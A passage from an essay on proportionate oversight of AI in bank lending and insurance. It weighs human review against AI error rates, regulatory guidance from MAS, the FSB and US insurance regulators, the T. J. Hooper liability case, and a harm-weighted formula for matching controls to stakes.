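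His comparison does show that many demands for a higher standard lack a baseline. The bank in the calculation knows that its officers got 8% wrong. A bank that never measured its officers' error rate cannot tell whether a model with 4% errors is better or worse than they are, and it should find out before adding controls to only one of them.

Heavy controls can also deter firms from using tools that would help people. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares human review of every decision to Britain's Locomotives Act 1865, which required someone to carry a red flag 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that AI can repeat the same error at scale, but thinks that testing before launch, live monitoring and automatic shutdowns control this risk better than a person reviewing each decision. He also suggests using a different AI model as an independent reviewer.

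A second model could read all 5,000 files in full, which an officer with 72 seconds per file cannot do. It would help more if it made different mistakes from the first model. If both models had learned from the same bank's past lending, both might underrate self-employed applicants, and their agreement would be weak evidence that an assessment was right.

Palmer quotes a 2025 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, which takes the opposite view about timing. The Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be effective if people can obtain a remedy only after a decision has affected them. This objection is strong where the harm is immediate, as when a bank freezes an account and the customer cannot pay her rent, but weaker for a loan refusal that the bank can reverse within a day. The red flag comparison also has limits. Governments eventually let cars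 travel without a flag, but they also introduced driving tests, compulsory insurance and vehicle safety standards. The controls moved to other points and became more extensive overall.

The harm from deterring AI use is easy to overlook in the error count. If expensive controls led the bank to give up its software, officers would go back to deciding 1,000 files and getting 80 wrong. Total errors would fall from 140 to 80, but each of those 1,000 applicants would be nearly three times as likely to receive a wrong decision, and the other 4,000 would have to wait or go elsewhere.

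The FSB warns that avoiding AI has risks too, such as missing fraud. In one of its case studies, a large regional bank uses machine learning to look for early signs of trouble among its small-business borrowers. In 2022 the bank identified, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty repaying, more than 95% of the loans that went bad. It contacted flagged businesses, and more than 80% of them avoided default. Some would have recovered anyway, and the case study does not give the number of false alarms. Even so, a bank that refused to use such a system might let some customers fail whom it could have helped.

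Reasonable care may eventually require using AI. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable after two barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. With radios, the captains would still have decided whether to shelter, much as a loan officer who uses AI still decides whether to approve a loan.

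Radios were cheap and already proven when the barges sank in 1928. A court would have less reason to require firms to use an AI system if nobody had measured its errors. The evidence that firms gather to satisfy regulators could therefore also create a duty to use the best tools. A lender that ignored a good model might then have to justify that decision as carefully as if it had followed a bad one.

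### Controls in proportion

A middle option, between an equal standard and a higher one for every use of AI, is to increase controls with the stakes, the number of decisions and how far people rely on the system. Regulators have largely adopted this approach. For example, MAS proposed that firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and match their controls to the result (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025)).

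American insurance regulators take a similar approach in a 2023 model bulletin. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's summary, an insurer's controls should reflect the type of decision, the possible harm to consumers, how much humans are involved, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on other companies' systems or data.

Neither list names volume separately, although a regulator could treat it as part of impact or harm. It deserves its own place, because a small mistake repeated thousands of times can do as much damage as a large one made once. One way to include it is to multiply the number of remaining errors by h, the average harm from each:

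N × e × (1 − d) × h

If each of the bank's 140 errors costs someone £300, the total harm is £42,000 a month. Suppose the bank also uses AI to help decide 40 large business loans a month, and two wrong decisions remain after review, each costing a firm £50,000. The harm from these loans is £100,000 a month. A bank that relaxed its controls whenever volume was low would relax them here, where the harm is greater. These totals are only a starting point, since money is a poor measure of discrimination and an average does not show who bears the harm.

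Different uses at the same bank would then need quite different controls:

| Use of AI | Stakes | Volume | Reliance | Controls in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to questions about branch opening hours | Low | High | High | Test before launch and check a small sample |
| Summarising accounts for a committee that decides large business loans | High | Low | Moderate, because members also read the accounts | Check every figure that affects the decision |
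| Recommending refusals of personal loans | Moderate to high | High | High, if officers usually agree | Test by group, monitor totals, review refusals and offer appeals |

Reliance is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on what officers do rather than how the bank describes their role. It can also grow after the bank has rated it, as officers get used to a system that is usually right.

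Insurance Thought Leadership recommends that firms increase review when something changes, such as the model, the data, the pattern of complaints or how often people override the AI's advice. It would let firms reduce review only if they can show the evidence that justified doing so. Regulators are developing ways to check such evidence. By March 2026, 12 American states were piloting a tool to help insurance regulators gather information about insurers' AI systems.

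Critics can fairly object that "proportionate" is vague and that firms usually assess their own risk. A lender that wants fewer controls can call a refused loan a minor inconvenience. Palmer also supports matching oversight to risk, and he accepts that a human who can hear the person affected and change the outcome is the right control for a small class of serious decisions. He disagrees with data protection authorities largely about how small that class should be. Appealing to proportionality will not settle this, since each side believes its own version is proportionate.

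Proportion is more useful when a bank has to decide where to spend limited attention. A bank that gives each of 5,000 files 72 seconds could instead give 30 seconds to each of the 4,000 that the system recommends approving and four minutes to each of the 1,000 that it recommends refusing, for the same total of 100 hours. Officers would have more than three times as long to catch a wrongful refusal, but they would catch fewer loans that the borrower cannot afford, and some of the approvals might count as automated decisions. The bank would have to watch the approved borrowers' repayments closely and move some time back to reviewing approvals if too many of them fell behind.
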